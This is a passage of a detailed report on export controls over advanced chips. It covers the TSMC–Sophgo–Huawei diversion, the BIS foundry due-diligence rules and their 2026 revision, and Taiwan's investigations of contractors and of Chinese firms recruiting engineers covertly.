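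Taiwanese officials could still require permits for later sales to a suspicious buyer by warning the exporter about that buyer. Washington has a similar power and used it against the same kind of trade in November 2024.

### The November 2024 order and the listing of Sophgo

That month the Commerce Department sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop shipping certain advanced chips to Chinese customers from 11 November. Reuters reported that the order covered chips of 7 nanometres or below for AI accelerators and graphics processors. In what export lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, BIS tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of shipment, which binds that company without a new regulation. BIS had sent one to the American chip-equipment maker Applied Materials in September 2020, three months before it put SMIC on the US Entity List, according to Mondaq.

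A letter is quick to issue, but it binds only the company that receives it, and its terms are not usually public. The order also went well beyond Sophgo, stopping Chinese designers that nobody had connected with Huawei. BIS apparently could let harmless chips through, because the foundry rule of January 2025 preserves exemptions it had granted in the previous twelve months from licence requirements imposed by such notices. The rule does not name the companies concerned.

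In January 2025 BIS added 16 companies and organisations, 14 in China and two in Singapore, to the US Entity List in a measure it tied to the foundry rule. Tweakers reports that BIS also listed Sophgo. TSMC could no longer supply Sophgo without a licence, but it had already stopped supplying it, so the listing mattered more for other suppliers.

After one intermediary is listed, Huawei could still order chips through another that is not. An intermediary designer needs a company registration, a plausible business and a chip layout. BIS wrote that it had seen "persistent efforts to evade" its controls through intermediaries and shell companies, and it concluded that a foundry should not rely on what a customer tells it.

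### How the foundry due-diligence rule works

BIS published the rule on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January. It applies to foundries and to packaging companies, known as OSATs (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test). When one of these companies wants to export a logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, it must presume that the chip is meant for a data centre and belongs in 3A090.a, the US category for the most powerful AI processors. The same presumption applies to any logic chip with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in modern processors. Unless the company overcomes the presumption, it must treat even a phone chip as a restricted AI processor.

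There were three ways to overcome it.

1. **The designer is trustworthy.** BIS listed 33 "approved" designers, including Nvidia, Apple, AMD and Taiwan's MediaTek, after checking their record. A designer could also count as "authorized" without being on that list. It had to have its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of the countries in two groups that the United States treats as reliable partners, and it could not be located in, or have an ultimate parent in, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. It also had to agree to supply information for reports to BIS.
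2. **The foundry packages the chip itself.** It must do so outside Macau and the embargoed countries, and it must attest that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.
3. **An approved packager does the packaging.** The packager makes the same attestation, with the same limits. BIS approved 24 of them at the outset, including ASE, Amkor, Samsung and TSMC itself.

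Overcoming the presumption does not remove the licence requirement for shipping AI processors to China. If Nvidia orders a chip that exceeds the thresholds, the chip still falls under 3A090.a. BIS simply accepts Nvidia's description of it. The presumption does not apply to finished boards and servers, so it mainly affects dies and chips on their way from the foundry to a designer or packager.

#### Counting the transistors

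BIS chose these tests because companies can check them. A foundry knows its own process, and it can learn the transistor count from the packager. The count is an estimate by formula:

transistors in a die = area of the die × number of transistors the process can fit in a square millimetre

The company adds up the dies in the package. This matters because a designer can order a die that looks modest and then have someone else join several into a powerful processor.

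Since October 2023, BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of a product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, whatever the customer claimed about its performance. This warning sign did not cover chips with fewer transistors, which BIS admitted in the new rule could also exceed the performance thresholds.

Huawei's die may have been one of them. Nvidia's A100, an AI processor that TSMC makes on a 7-nanometre process, has 54.2 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres, or about 66 million per square millimetre. At that density, a 910B die would have about 44 billion:

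666 mm² × 66 million = about 44 billion

That is below the old warning level and well above the new limit of 30 billion. The rule's formula would put the die even further over the limit, because it uses the density the process can achieve rather than the chip's actual density. TSMC's first 7-nanometre process can achieve roughly 90 million transistors per square millimetre, which gives about 60 billion for the die.

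The rule would have required TSMC to get a licence for Sophgo's order, as the press described it, even if TSMC believed everything Sophgo told it. Sophgo is Chinese, so it could not have been approved or authorized. If the dies went to China for packaging, neither packaging route was open, and the transistor count would have ruled out both routes anyway.

#### What the foundry reports

The rule is weaker against a front company in a friendly country. A designer registered in Japan with a hidden Chinese owner does not qualify as authorized, but the foundry has to discover that owner. BIS therefore required foundries to report every quarter on the authorized designers whose presumed or actual 3A090.a chips they make. Each report lists the designer's name, address and contact, the product names, any known model numbers and the quantity sold. The first report was due on 31 May 2025 and covered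 the three months from 31 January.

The foundry also completes a vetting form for each of these customers. It records whether the designer is a legitimate business, whether the designer or another party to the deal matches a name on US screening lists, and whether there are warning signs, such as a freight forwarder as the final destination or a buyer who seems to be overpaying. If any answer raises a concern the foundry can't explain, it must investigate before going ahead. BIS asked foundries rather than designers for the reports because only a few foundries can make such chips.

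Authorized status was meant to be temporary. After 13 April 2026, a designer would have kept it only by applying for approval, and then for just 180 days. That April, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026, to give companies more time to apply and the bureau more time to process the applications. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told S&P Global that designers from allied countries could therefore keep their status without worrying about the 180-day limit. The extension also meant that the weaker form of vetting would last until the end of 2026.

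### The possible billion-dollar penalty

In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more over the chips that reached Huawei. Its sources were anonymous, as in Tweakers's summary of the report. Applying the statutory maximum of twice the transaction value to the $500 million estimate gives:

2 × $500 million = $1 billion

BIS used this method in its February 2026 settlement with Applied Materials, which had shipped chipmaking equipment worth about $126 million to SMIC and its subsidiaries by way of South Korea. The company paid $252,500,300, which is twice $126,250,150. Mondaq describes the payment as the legal maximum.

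For TSMC, however, the $1 billion is a maximum based on an uncertain estimate. Moolenaar's letter repeats the $500 million figure but cites SemiAnalysis for it, so the letter adds no independent evidence. Some of the orders may also have been legal. Moolenaar dates the diversion to 2023 and 2024, and BIS tightened its performance thresholds in October 2023. A die that TSMC shipped before the change might have been legal, unless TSMC knew it was for Huawei.

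BIS could argue that TSMC violated the rules because it knew the dies were for Huawei, or had enough warning to count as knowing, which would bring the dies under the FDPR for Huawei. Or it could argue that the dies exceeded the performance thresholds and needed a licence for China no matter who the customer was. The second argument looks easier to prove, because the Commerce Department can measure a die from a 910B, and BIS can impose a civil penalty for an unlicensed export without showing intent. An analyst quoted by Reuters made a point closer to the first argument, that the risk of the technology reaching a company like Huawei had been too high for TSMC to supply the chips.

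The Applied Materials case is also a poor guide to how much of the maximum penalty TSMC would pay. The company knew its customer was SMIC, and BIS had told it in writing that it needed a licence for certain exports to SMIC. It nevertheless had South Korean staff finish and test partly built machines, and argued that this made them foreign products outside American rules. BIS counted 56 violations between November 2020 and July 2022, and in its charges cited internal company messages about the urgency of setting up the Korean route and the risk of losing SMIC to competitors.

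If the press accounts are right, Sophgo deceived TSMC, and TSMC stopped the shipments and notified the Commerce Department. BIS usually settles for less than the maximum penalty, often much less, and gives credit for voluntary disclosure. That credit may be limited here, because a company normally has to disclose a violation before the government learns of it from someone else.

An export ban might hurt TSMC more than a fine. Besides its fine, Applied Materials received a three-year ban on exporting under US rules, which BIS suspended on condition that the company pays the fine and completes two audits. A similar ban on TSMC, if BIS ever activated it, could cut the company off from the American machines and parts its plants depend on. BIS would have strong reasons to avoid that, because TSMC makes most of the advanced processors that American companies sell.

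Moolenaar still called the penalty "potential" in August 2026, sixteen months after the Reuters report. BIS may still have been pursuing the matter, since the Applied Materials settlement came more than three and a half years after the last shipment it covered. TSMC was still supplying Sophgo in October 2024, so a comparable interval would put a settlement in 2028.

### A presumption without a licence requirement

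The foundry rule required foundries to presume that a chip was an AI processor, but a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence for such chips worldwide. The Biden administration had issued both rules in the same week, and the Diffusion Rule set different licensing conditions for different groups of countries. On 13 May 2025, while the penalty was still undecided, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which created a legal problem for the foundry rule.

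The older American licence requirements for AI chips going to China still applied, so the gap concerned shipments to third countries. For example, a designer in Malaysia might order large 7-nanometre dies from TSMC and have them shipped to a packager there. Under the foundry rule, TSMC would have to presume that the dies were AI processors. But if the worldwide requirement was not in force, TSMC needed no licence to send AI processors to Malaysia, and the presumption had no effect. Someone could then move the dies on to China.

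Members of both parties objected. In June 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, asked BIS to deal with overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms that might order custom chips from foundries such as TSMC, the Miami Herald reports. On 17 July, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argued in a letter to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, that the administration had removed the requirement that made the foundry rule work (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She asked for every quarterly report and vetting form that foundries had filed since May 2025.

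Warren noted that BIS had closed a related gap on 31 May 2026, with guidance on AI chips for companies abroad that have Chinese headquarters, but had not mentioned foundries. On 17 June, BIS published answers to common questions about that guidance, again without mentioning foundries. BIS first gave the file a name beginning "fdd-faqs", apparently for "foundry due diligence", and later changed it. The original name suggests that officials had considered addressing foundries. Three days before Warren's letter, Kessler had testified that supplying AI chips to a Chinese front company would be a violation. But a foundry can refuse a customer on that ground only if it knows the customer is a front.

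Moolenaar sent his letter to Kessler on 6 August. He was less sure than Warren that the requirement had lapsed, and called its status ambiguous. He wrote that many in the industry seemed to regard it as still in force and that, to his knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had kept to it. He worried that they might stop, or later use the ambiguity as a defence, and warned that this would "dramatically increase the risk of another SophGo-like export control failure". He proposed that BIS either issue guidance confirming the requirement, or formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule and write a separate worldwide requirement for foundries and packagers into section 744.23 of its regulations. The Commerce Department, TSMC, Huawei and Sophgo did not respond to Reuters' questions about the letter, according to Alper.

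Warren's account of the legal gap is persuasive, but neither letter identifies a shipment that exploited it. Moolenaar asked BIS whether it had found any such diversion.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

BIS took Moolenaar's second option. On 16 November it released a rule, effective 19 November, that repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and amended section 744.23 to add a worldwide licence requirement for foundries and packagers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presented the rule as a measure against Chinese companies that use AI chips remotely through data centres in other countries. It did not mention foundries, although the rule changed the requirements for them substantially.

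According to the National Law Review (2026), the new requirement means a foundry or packager needs a licence to ship a 3A090.a chip to any destination if the designer is neither approved nor authorized. The presumption about advanced chips is therefore again backed by a licence requirement that does not depend on the AI Diffusion Rule.

BIS also narrowed the packaging routes, which no longer apply if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, in another country on several US lists of security concern, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers those last five countries to have a high risk of diversion. A Chinese company therefore can't use the routes by ordering through a subsidiary in Japan, provided that the foundry finds out who owns the subsidiary.

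| Designer of an advanced logic chip | From January 2025 | From 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, such as Nvidia or MediaTek | BIS accepts its description of the chip | Unchanged |
| Taiwanese or Japanese, not yet approved | Authorized, if the foundry reports on it | Unchanged until the end of 2026, then only for 180 days after it applies for approval |
| Singaporean or Malaysian, not approved | Presumption overcome by a low transistor count | Foundry or packager generally needs a licence |
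| Chinese | Presumption overcome by a low transistor count | Foundry or packager generally needs a licence |

The change affects Chinese chip designers well outside AI. Before November, TSMC could make a 7-nanometre phone chip for a Chinese company without a licence if an approved packager attested to a low transistor count. Without that route, the chip is presumed to be an AI processor, and the company can't become an approved designer because BIS does not accept companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. BIS's licensing decisions will determine whether this stops the trade or only slows it.

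The restrictions also hurt some chip designers in friendly countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) singles out Israel, which is in neither of the eligible country groups, so its companies can't count as authorized. Their advanced chips now need licences unless BIS has already approved the companies. In South Korea, the trade newspaper Electronic Times reported fears of harm to Samsung's foundry business and to Korean packagers, which had used the approved-packager route to handle orders from designers in third countries quickly. The newspaper said the restrictions were meant to stop Chinese firms from getting advanced chips through shell companies in those countries.

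BIS also interpreted an older control on AI hardware "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters. According to Holland & Knight, it wrote that these words had always covered goods that such an entity bought indirectly, and that companies that had read them more narrowly and broken the rule should report themselves. This would cover a purchase through an intermediary even if the goods never went directly to the Chinese company. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls BIS's related claims about past data-centre deployments "significant but contestable".

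UDN's *美國BIS對超級智慧晶片、伺服器遠端存取出口管制升級 經濟部說話了* (2026) reports that Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs responded on 17 November. The ministry said that the United States was trying to close possible loopholes, and that the ministry would keep discussing control methods with Washington to stop illegal transshipment. It mentioned that the two sides had promised to cooperate on export controls in their February 2026 trade agreement. It also said that Taiwanese chip and server makers mainly manufacture to order, so if the new rule covered an export, the American customer that placed the order would apply to BIS for the licence.

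That describes most of TSMC's AI business reasonably well, since it consists largely of chips for American designers, but it leaves out the kind of order that led to the foundry rule. Sophgo was a Chinese customer that ordered from TSMC without an American company as intermediary. In its summary of the new rule, the ministry acknowledged that even approved foundries and packagers would lose their exemption when the designer was in China or one of the five other countries. Those orders may have no American customer to apply for a licence, and the foundry or packager that ships the chips has to make sure the shipment is licensed.

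## Taiwan's investigations of suppliers and front companies tied to Chinese chipmakers

The American foundry rules cover chips that leave a Taiwanese factory, but Huawei and SMIC could also make chips in China by hiring Taiwanese contractors to build plants and Taiwanese engineers to run them. Taiwan's government has questioned four Taiwanese contractors about their work at plants linked to Huawei. It has also raided the offices of Chinese companies, including SMIC, that it suspected of secretly recruiting engineers. In both investigations, officials relied mostly on the law that governs investment and business between Taiwan and mainland China, and little on the Foreign Trade Act.

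### Four contractors at three plants in Shenzhen

In October 2023 Bloomberg reported that four Taiwanese companies were helping to build chip plants in Shenzhen for three little-known firms tied to Huawei: Pengxinwei, Pensun and SwaySure. Its reporters had visited the sites in late August and identified some of the contractors by the names on their workers' safety vests, according to the story's opening, reproduced by OODA Loop. According to Taipei Times (2023), Bloomberg suggested that Huawei relied on the three firms to make chips to its designs, and cited the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, for the claim that Huawei had set up a "shadow network" of chipmakers with Chinese government support.

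A March 2025 report by the Control Yuan, the branch of Taiwan's government that investigates the conduct of officials, gives the fullest public account of what each contractor did. It sets out Bloomberg's claims alongside the companies' replies.

| Taiwanese company | Plant | Work it acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| L&K Engineering, through a Chinese subsidiary | Pengxinwei and Pensun | Interior fitting-out, electrical and piping work |
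| Topco Scientific, through a Chinese subsidiary | Pengxinwei | Wastewater treatment |
| United Integrated Services, through a Chinese subsidiary | SwaySure | Interior renovation |
| Cica-Huntek Chemical Technology | Pengxinwei and Pensun | Systems that supply chemicals to the plant |

All four companies denied wrongdoing and said they had provided no semiconductor materials or equipment, according to ABC 17 News' *Taiwan investigates firms that worked with Chinese companies reportedly supplying Huawei*. United Integrated Services also said it had never signed a contract with Huawei, which did little to rebut Bloomberg's report that it worked for SwaySure and that SwaySure was tied to Huawei. Topco said its subsidiary had won the wastewater job in early 2022, before the United States put Pengxinwei on its Entity List that December.

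The companies said they worked on "parts of the facilities that are not strategically important" (quoted in Taiwan News, 2023). But a chip plant can't run without this work, even though it doesn't teach a customer how to make a 7-nanometre transistor. A speck of dust can ruin a die, so the air in the production area has to be far cleaner than in an operating theatre. The acids and solvents also have to reach the machines almost free of impurities. Taiwan's contractors have learned to meet these requirements by building a great many plants.

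How much the four Taiwanese companies helped Huawei therefore depends on whether the plants' owners could have hired someone else. Bloomberg's list of suppliers also included Air Liquide, a French producer of industrial gases, and China has its own cleanroom builders. The plants would probably have been built without the Taiwanese companies, though perhaps later or with more faults in their first months.

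### What the economy ministry looked for

Before her ministry had investigated the case, then economy minister Wang Mei-hua said that the four companies had not supplied key technologies or equipment to Huawei, and described their work as low-end, such as handling wastewater, according to Taipei Times (2023). By 6 October the ministry had summoned the companies for questioning, Newsday (2023) reported. A legislator asked for preliminary findings within a month, according to the South China Morning Post.

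The International Trade Administration examined whether the four companies had exported controlled goods, according to *MOEA investigates IC suppliers*, a notice from the European chamber of commerce in Taiwan (ECCT). The facts the companies admitted made a violation unlikely. Pipes, wall panels and water treatment tanks are not among the twelve kinds of equipment restricted for mainland China. None of the work clearly matched the dual-use list either, although that list includes some valves and pumps for corrosive chemicals. Three of the four had also worked through subsidiaries in China. If a subsidiary buys its materials in China and installs them there, no goods leave Taiwan, so no export license is needed.

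The ministry's investment officials had a more promising line of inquiry, because a Taiwanese company needs approval to invest in mainland China and the approval covers a stated line of business. Wang said the ministry would check whether the firms' activities "matched up" with what it had approved, and that the maximum fine was NT$25 million (about US$775,000), according to The Standard's *Taiwan probes four firms accused of helping China's Huawei*. The customer's identity doesn't matter under this test. A subsidiary approved to build cleanrooms may build one for Pengxinwei, and it breaks the rules only if it does some other kind of work.

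The ministry said it would also look into possible breaches of US sanctions, although BIS enforces those. US restrictions depended partly on the customer, and a contract signed before Pengxinwei's listing did not by itself exempt later deliveries. Topco's point about timing therefore helps it only with deliveries made before the listing. Cica-Huntek said it had taken on work for Pengxinwei and Pensun from June 2022, so some of its deliveries to Pengxinwei may have come after the listing. Even then, it would have needed a licence only for items subject to US rules. A lawyer who had seen Bloomberg's findings said it would take much more information to tell whether the companies had violated the sanctions. The US did not add Pensun and SwaySure to its Entity List until December 2024.

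The published version of the Control Yuan's report, released seventeen months after the Bloomberg story, records no fine against any of the four companies and no finding that they exported controlled goods. This does not fully clear them, because the Control Yuan withheld the second of its three findings and sent it to the economy ministry with a request to review and improve. In the published findings, the Control Yuan criticises Taiwan's legal protection of sensitive technology as scattered across several statutes and regulations, and says officials should review these regularly and enforce them more systematically.

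According to a footnote in the same report, Topco's chairman at the time of the Bloomberg story, Kuo Jyh-huei, became economy minister in May 2024, which put him in charge of the ministry that had been investigating his former company. The published findings do not suggest that he interfered.

### Bitmain's engineers and the law on unlicensed business

Huawei's plants in Shenzhen hired Taiwanese contractors openly enough that the contractors' workers wore company vests. Chinese companies that want Taiwanese engineers to work for them in Taiwan, however, usually have to operate secretly. According to Reuters' *Taiwan investigates 17 Chinese firms for suspected poaching of high-tech talent* (2026), Taiwanese law bars Chinese investment in some parts of the chip industry, including chip design, and requires a review for others, such as packaging.

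An early case involved Bitmain, a Chinese maker of cryptocurrency mining equipment with ties to Sophgo. In March 2021 prosecutors in New Taipei accused Bitmain of secretly setting up two chip design firms in Taiwan, WiseCore and IC Link, and using them to recruit more than a hundred engineers over about three years. The prosecutors, who questioned 19 people, said the aim was to develop AI chips for China.

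Bitmain's alleged offence was doing business in Taiwan without permission. Under Article 40-1 of the Act Governing Relations between the People of the Taiwan Area and the Mainland Area (the cross-strait act), a Chinese company may operate in Taiwan only after the government has approved it and it has set up a registered branch or office. If it opens an office in Hsinchu and hires engineers to design chips there without that approval, the people responsible commit an offence under Article 93-2. Taiwanese engineers are generally free to work for a Chinese company, and it is not a crime for the company to offer them twice their salary.

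When prosecutors brought the Bitmain accusations, the maximum penalty under that article was a year in prison and a fine of NT$150,000 (about US$5,000). In May 2022 the legislature raised the maximum to three years and NT$15 million. It also amended the National Security Act to create the crime of economic espionage, which covers stealing trade secrets in "national core key technologies" for a foreign or hostile power.

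| Conduct | Law | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A Taiwanese firm invests in China without approval | Cross-strait act, Articles 35 and 86 | Fine of NT$25 million, with prison possible in some cases if the firm ignores an order to stop |
| A Chinese investor buys into a Taiwanese business without approval | Cross-strait act, Articles 73 and 93-1 | Fine of NT$25 million |
| A Chinese firm does business in Taiwan without approval | Cross-strait act, Articles 40-1 and 93-2 | Three years in prison and a fine of NT$15 million |
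| Someone steals core technology secrets for a foreign or hostile power | National Security Act | Twelve years in prison and a fine of NT$100 million |

The espionage law carries by far the heaviest penalty, but it is hard to use against a recruiter. The skill and experience an engineer takes to a new employer are not trade secrets. Prosecutors would have to show that the engineer also took specific protected information and that it belonged to a technology on the government's list, a list that did not exist until December 2023. An expert whom the Control Yuan consulted said the strict definitions of core technology and trade secrets made such cases difficult in practice. To prove unlicensed business, prosecutors need only show that a Chinese company was operating in Taiwan without approval.

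### SMIC's Samoan company and the raids since 2022

The Ministry of Justice Investigation Bureau, which handles national security cases and serious economic crime, carries out most of these investigations with local prosecutors. In the last week of May 2022, days after the legislature raised the penalties, the bureau raided ten Chinese companies or their research centres. GigaDevice, a Beijing memory chip designer, was among them, according to a note by the American law firm Winston & Strawn, *Taiwan's MOJ Raids 10 Chinese Tech Companies for Local Talent Poaching* (2022).

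In March 2025, the bureau said that SMIC had set up a branch in Taiwan under the guise of a Samoan company and used it to try to hire local engineers, Taipei Times (2025) reported. SMIC did not respond to requests for comment. The branch was one target of an operation against eleven Chinese companies between 18 and 27 March. More than 180 investigators searched 34 places in six cities and questioned 90 people, some of them as witnesses rather than suspects, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese authorities accuse SMIC and allies of poaching engineers*.

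The bureau gave more detail about a smaller company, Shenzhen Torey Microelectronics. It alleged that Torey had opened offices in Tainan and Hsinchu without approval and under false names, and that its managers regularly passed the results of chip development work to the parent company in China, according to heise online's *China is said to have illegally poached chip engineers for many years*. This allegation is more serious than the one against SMIC because it describes a working design office in Taiwan whose output went to China. SMIC was publicly accused only of hiding its identity and trying to recruit. The bureau did not say how many engineers SMIC had hired or what they worked on.

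Two larger operations followed in 2026.

| Operation | Chinese companies | Sites searched | People questioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 10 | Not given | Nearly 70 |
| March 2025 | 11 | 34 | 90 |
| March 2026 | 11 | 49 | 90 |
| July and August 2026 | 17 | 64 | 114 |

The figures for May 2022 come from Taiwan News. In the March 2026 operation, Hsinchu prosecutors named chip designers such as Yeestor and SG Micro, along with companies from other industries, including Anker, which makes phone chargers (Liao, Weng and Pan, 2026, *Prosecutors probe China talent poaching*). In August the bureau named the Shanghai arm of ACM Research, which makes wafer-cleaning machines, and the chip designers Goke and Actions Technology.

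The authorities did not connect any of these companies' recruitment with SMIC or Huawei. ACM has the closest link, because its American parent has named SMIC as a major customer in its annual reports. Better cleaning machines would help SMIC, but selling equipment to SMIC is not evidence that ACM recruited on its behalf. Neither set of 2026 announcements mentioned a charge or verdict against SMIC over the Samoan company.

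The bureau had counted more than 40 cases by September 2022. Reuters' *Taiwan says China's SMIC suspected of illegally luring tech workers* reports that the count had passed 100 by March 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan cracks down on tech businesses with illegal Chinese ownership* gives the most recent total, 166 investigations since 2020 and at least 36 convictions. That is roughly one conviction for every five investigations, but the share of companies that courts have punished could be higher or lower than a fifth, because some investigations are still open and one investigation can lead to several convictions.

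### How investigators prove who owns a company

Some Chinese companies hide their ownership of Taiwanese firms by holding them through Samoa, whose offshore register does not show the public who a company's shareholders are. A Taiwanese official who looks up the parent of a new firm in Hsinchu finds the name of a Samoan company and an agent's address. Other Chinese companies pay a Taiwanese citizen to register the business as his own, so the records show no foreign owner.

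Investigators can trace a company's owners when it is registered in a less secretive country. Taipei Times (2025) describes a case from outside the chip industry, in which a company called AnyTech, registered in Singapore, worked on the credit card system of Cathay United Bank, one of Taiwan's largest banks. Investigators found that some of AnyTech's money came from Rivere Tech in Beijing, and that a Chinese state fund for small businesses owned 25 per cent of Rivere. The Chinese finance ministry was a major shareholder in the fund. Rivere would have counted as Chinese even without the fund's stake, since it is a Beijing company, but the stake made the investment look more sensitive.

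Finding Chinese money in the chain does not settle the matter. Taiwan treats a company from a third country as a Chinese investor if people or companies from mainland China hold more than 30 per cent of it or control it. Since the end of 2020 officials have applied this test at each level of the chain. Suppose that a Chinese company owns 40 per cent of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 40 per cent of a second one that invests in Taiwan. Multiplying the two stakes gives

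0.40 × 0.40 = 16 per cent

which is well below the limit. Under the present method the first holding company counts as Chinese because 40 is more than 30, and the second counts as Chinese for the same reason. An investor can no longer get under the limit just by adding companies to the chain.

Taiwan's separate, looser rules for Hong Kong investors create another difficulty. The Control Yuan once examined how a company with suspected mainland backing had acquired a majority stake in a logistics firm with warehouses in Taiwan's science parks. Chipmakers stored goods in those warehouses, which raised concerns that their trade secrets might leak. The Control Yuan asked the agencies, as one of its first questions, how they distinguished mainland capital from Hong Kong capital.

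To support a charge of unlicensed business, prosecutors can show who the office in Taiwan really works for. Useful evidence would include who funds the salaries, who approves new hires, and who receives the finished designs. Most of it is in bank records, on office computers and on the engineers' phones. That probably explains why the bureau searches dozens of places within a few days and questions so many employees, who may know that their managers at a nominally Samoan company report to Shanghai.

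Since November 2022, officials have also been able to fine people who lend their names to an unapproved Chinese investor, according to a Control Yuan record of the changes. This gives nominal owners a reason to cooperate. Previously, they could take a fee for their signatures and risk much less if the arrangement was discovered.

### What the penalties cost the companies

A 2025 case with no known connection to SMIC or Huawei shows the penalties a conviction can bring. The Hsinchu District Court found a technology company, 萬典科技, guilty of unlicensed business under Article 93-2 and fined it NT$500,000, or about US$17,000 (*刑事判決113年度易字第776號*). It sentenced the company's representative to six months in prison and a second defendant to five months, and suspended the second sentence. The court allowed both defendants to pay NT$1,000 per day instead of serving time, which comes to about NT$180,000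 for six months. Six months is the longest sentence that Taiwanese law lets a defendant replace with a payment. The defendants had admitted the offence, so prosecutors did not have to prove a disputed chain of ownership at a full trial.

An experienced chip designer in Taiwan can earn NT$2 million a year or more. The fine and the payment in place of prison totalled NT$680,000, about four months of that salary. A Chinese company with a few dozen such designers in a hidden office could treat that as a minor business expense. The fine was more than three times the old maximum, so the 2022 reform did make a difference, but it was only about 3 per cent of the new maximum of NT$15 million. Even the new maximum would be less than a tenth of a year's pay for a hundred engineers, the number in the Bitmain case.

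Taiwanese companies that invest in China without approval have also faced small fines. Hon Hai, the Taiwanese manufacturer also called Foxconn, took an unapproved stake in a Chinese chip company through a subsidiary. The subsidiary later agreed to sell the stake for at least 5.38 billion yuan (US$793 million), and Taiwan fined Hon Hai NT$10 million, according to Taipei Times (2023), or about 0.04 per cent of the sale price. Hon Hai told its shareholders that the fine equalled 0.00015 per cent of its annual sales and was unlikely to affect them. The four contractors in Shenzhen each faced a maximum fine of NT$25 million, which is 2.5 per cent of a NT$1 billion contract, a size not unusual for fitting out a chip plant.

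Companies risk more than fines. A raid can close an office and disperse its staff, and engineers who have been interrogated may not want to work for another front company. A local manager also ends up with a criminal record, while the executives in China who sent him remain out of reach. Contractors probably worry more about how their other customers will react. United Integrated Services, for example, builds cleanrooms for TSMC, which would have good reason to avoid a supplier under American sanctions.

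The number of operations can't show whether any of this deters recruiters. The bureau searched nearly twice as many places in the summer of 2026 as in March 2025, but it also sent nearly twice as many investigators. The Control Yuan thought the stronger laws mattered less than whether officials had the capacity to investigate and whether convictions and penalties followed.

### The case for calling it ordinary commerce

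*Taiwan firms say business with Huawei-linked China chipmakers not illegal* (Focus Taiwan, 2023) reports that two of the contractors said their dealings in China broke neither US sanctions nor Taiwan's national security laws. Nothing Taiwan's government has published contradicts them. The government had generally allowed such work for decades, and by the end of 2024 it had approved more than US$210 billion of Taiwanese investment in China. Topco's customer was not on any sanctions list when the job began. It is hard to blame a plumbing contractor for doing this work when no policy prohibited it. If the government thinks nobody should build a chip plant for Huawei, it can pass a law against it, and companies can then price their bids accordingly.

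The Control Yuan answered that Taiwan should not treat China like any other market, because China threatens to invade. It recalled that American officials had warned Taiwan in 2003 that Taiwanese technology could end up in Chinese missiles. This is a good reason to change the law, but a weaker one for punishing companies under the old law.

The bureau said in 2022 that most of the companies it had caught hid the source of their money behind an entity in a third country, and that this went beyond normal business competition, Taiwan News reported. On this view, a company that was only offering engineers better pay would not need to pose as Samoan. But a Chinese chip designer that applied openly would be refused, because the law closes chip design to Chinese investors. The disguise shows that the company knew about the ban, but it is weak evidence of whether the company meant to steal anything.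 Engineers benefit when another employer bids for them, and Taiwanese chip companies that complain of poaching could keep more of their staff by paying them more.

That reply is weaker for an office like the one Torey allegedly ran. If its engineers brought designs or production methods from their last employer, the higher salary partly paid for something they did not own. That employer would also struggle to detect the theft, since it would not know that a Chinese competitor had opened nearby.

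One of the Control Yuan's experts said that Taiwanese companies dependent on the Chinese market oppose tighter controls, while those that compete with Chinese companies want the government's protection. Taiwan had twice tried to pass a single law on sensitive technology, but both attempts failed after companies objected that it covered too much. The same expert proposed a narrower export control law and thought that the economy ministry should not run it.

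## The June 2025 listing of Huawei and SMIC

On 10 June 2025 the International Trade Administration added Huawei and SMIC to Taiwan's entity list. From then on, Taiwanese companies needed a permit to export pipes, chemicals or almost anything else to either company. Taiwan had no such requirement when the four contractors took on their work in Shenzhen. But the requirement works only if the exporter knows who will end up with the goods, and TSMC had apparently made at least two million dies for Huawei without knowing it.

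### How the two companies came to be on the list

The update added 601 names from Russia, Pakistan, Iran, Myanmar and mainland China. It brought the list to 10,844 entities and people, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan adds Huawei, SMIC to export control list* (2025). The agency did not announce the change at first. Taipei Times reports that Huawei and SMIC appeared on Saturday 14 June in the version on the agency's website, which also lists the Taliban and al-Qaeda. Bloomberg published the news on Sunday, and the agency confirmed it later that day. Taiwan had never used the list against major Chinese companies, according to Bloomberg, as summarised in Mothership's *Taiwan blacklists China's Huawei & SMIC, makers of advanced AI chips* (2025).

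Taiwan also listed subsidiaries, though press accounts do not name them. Taipei Times mentions "several", and Evertiq (2025) refers to "many of their international subsidiaries". The names matter to exporters because both groups operate through many separate companies. SMIC, for example, runs its plants in Shanghai, Beijing and Shenzhen through different subsidiaries. If one of them is missing from the list, a supplier could argue that its buyer is not a listed entity. The supplier would still need a permit if it knew that a listed company was the ultimate user.

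The agency said it had acted "based on the prevention of arms proliferation and other national security considerations", according to Business Recorder. It said the update came from a regular review in which officials from several agencies consult the lists of the United Nations Security Council and allied countries. Min-yen Chiang, a fellow at a government-funded think tank in Taipei, told Liu that Taiwan was only the second country, after the United States, to put both companies on a public export control list. If he is right, the model for listing them was the US Entity List, since the Security Council, where China has a veto, has never sanctioned either company.

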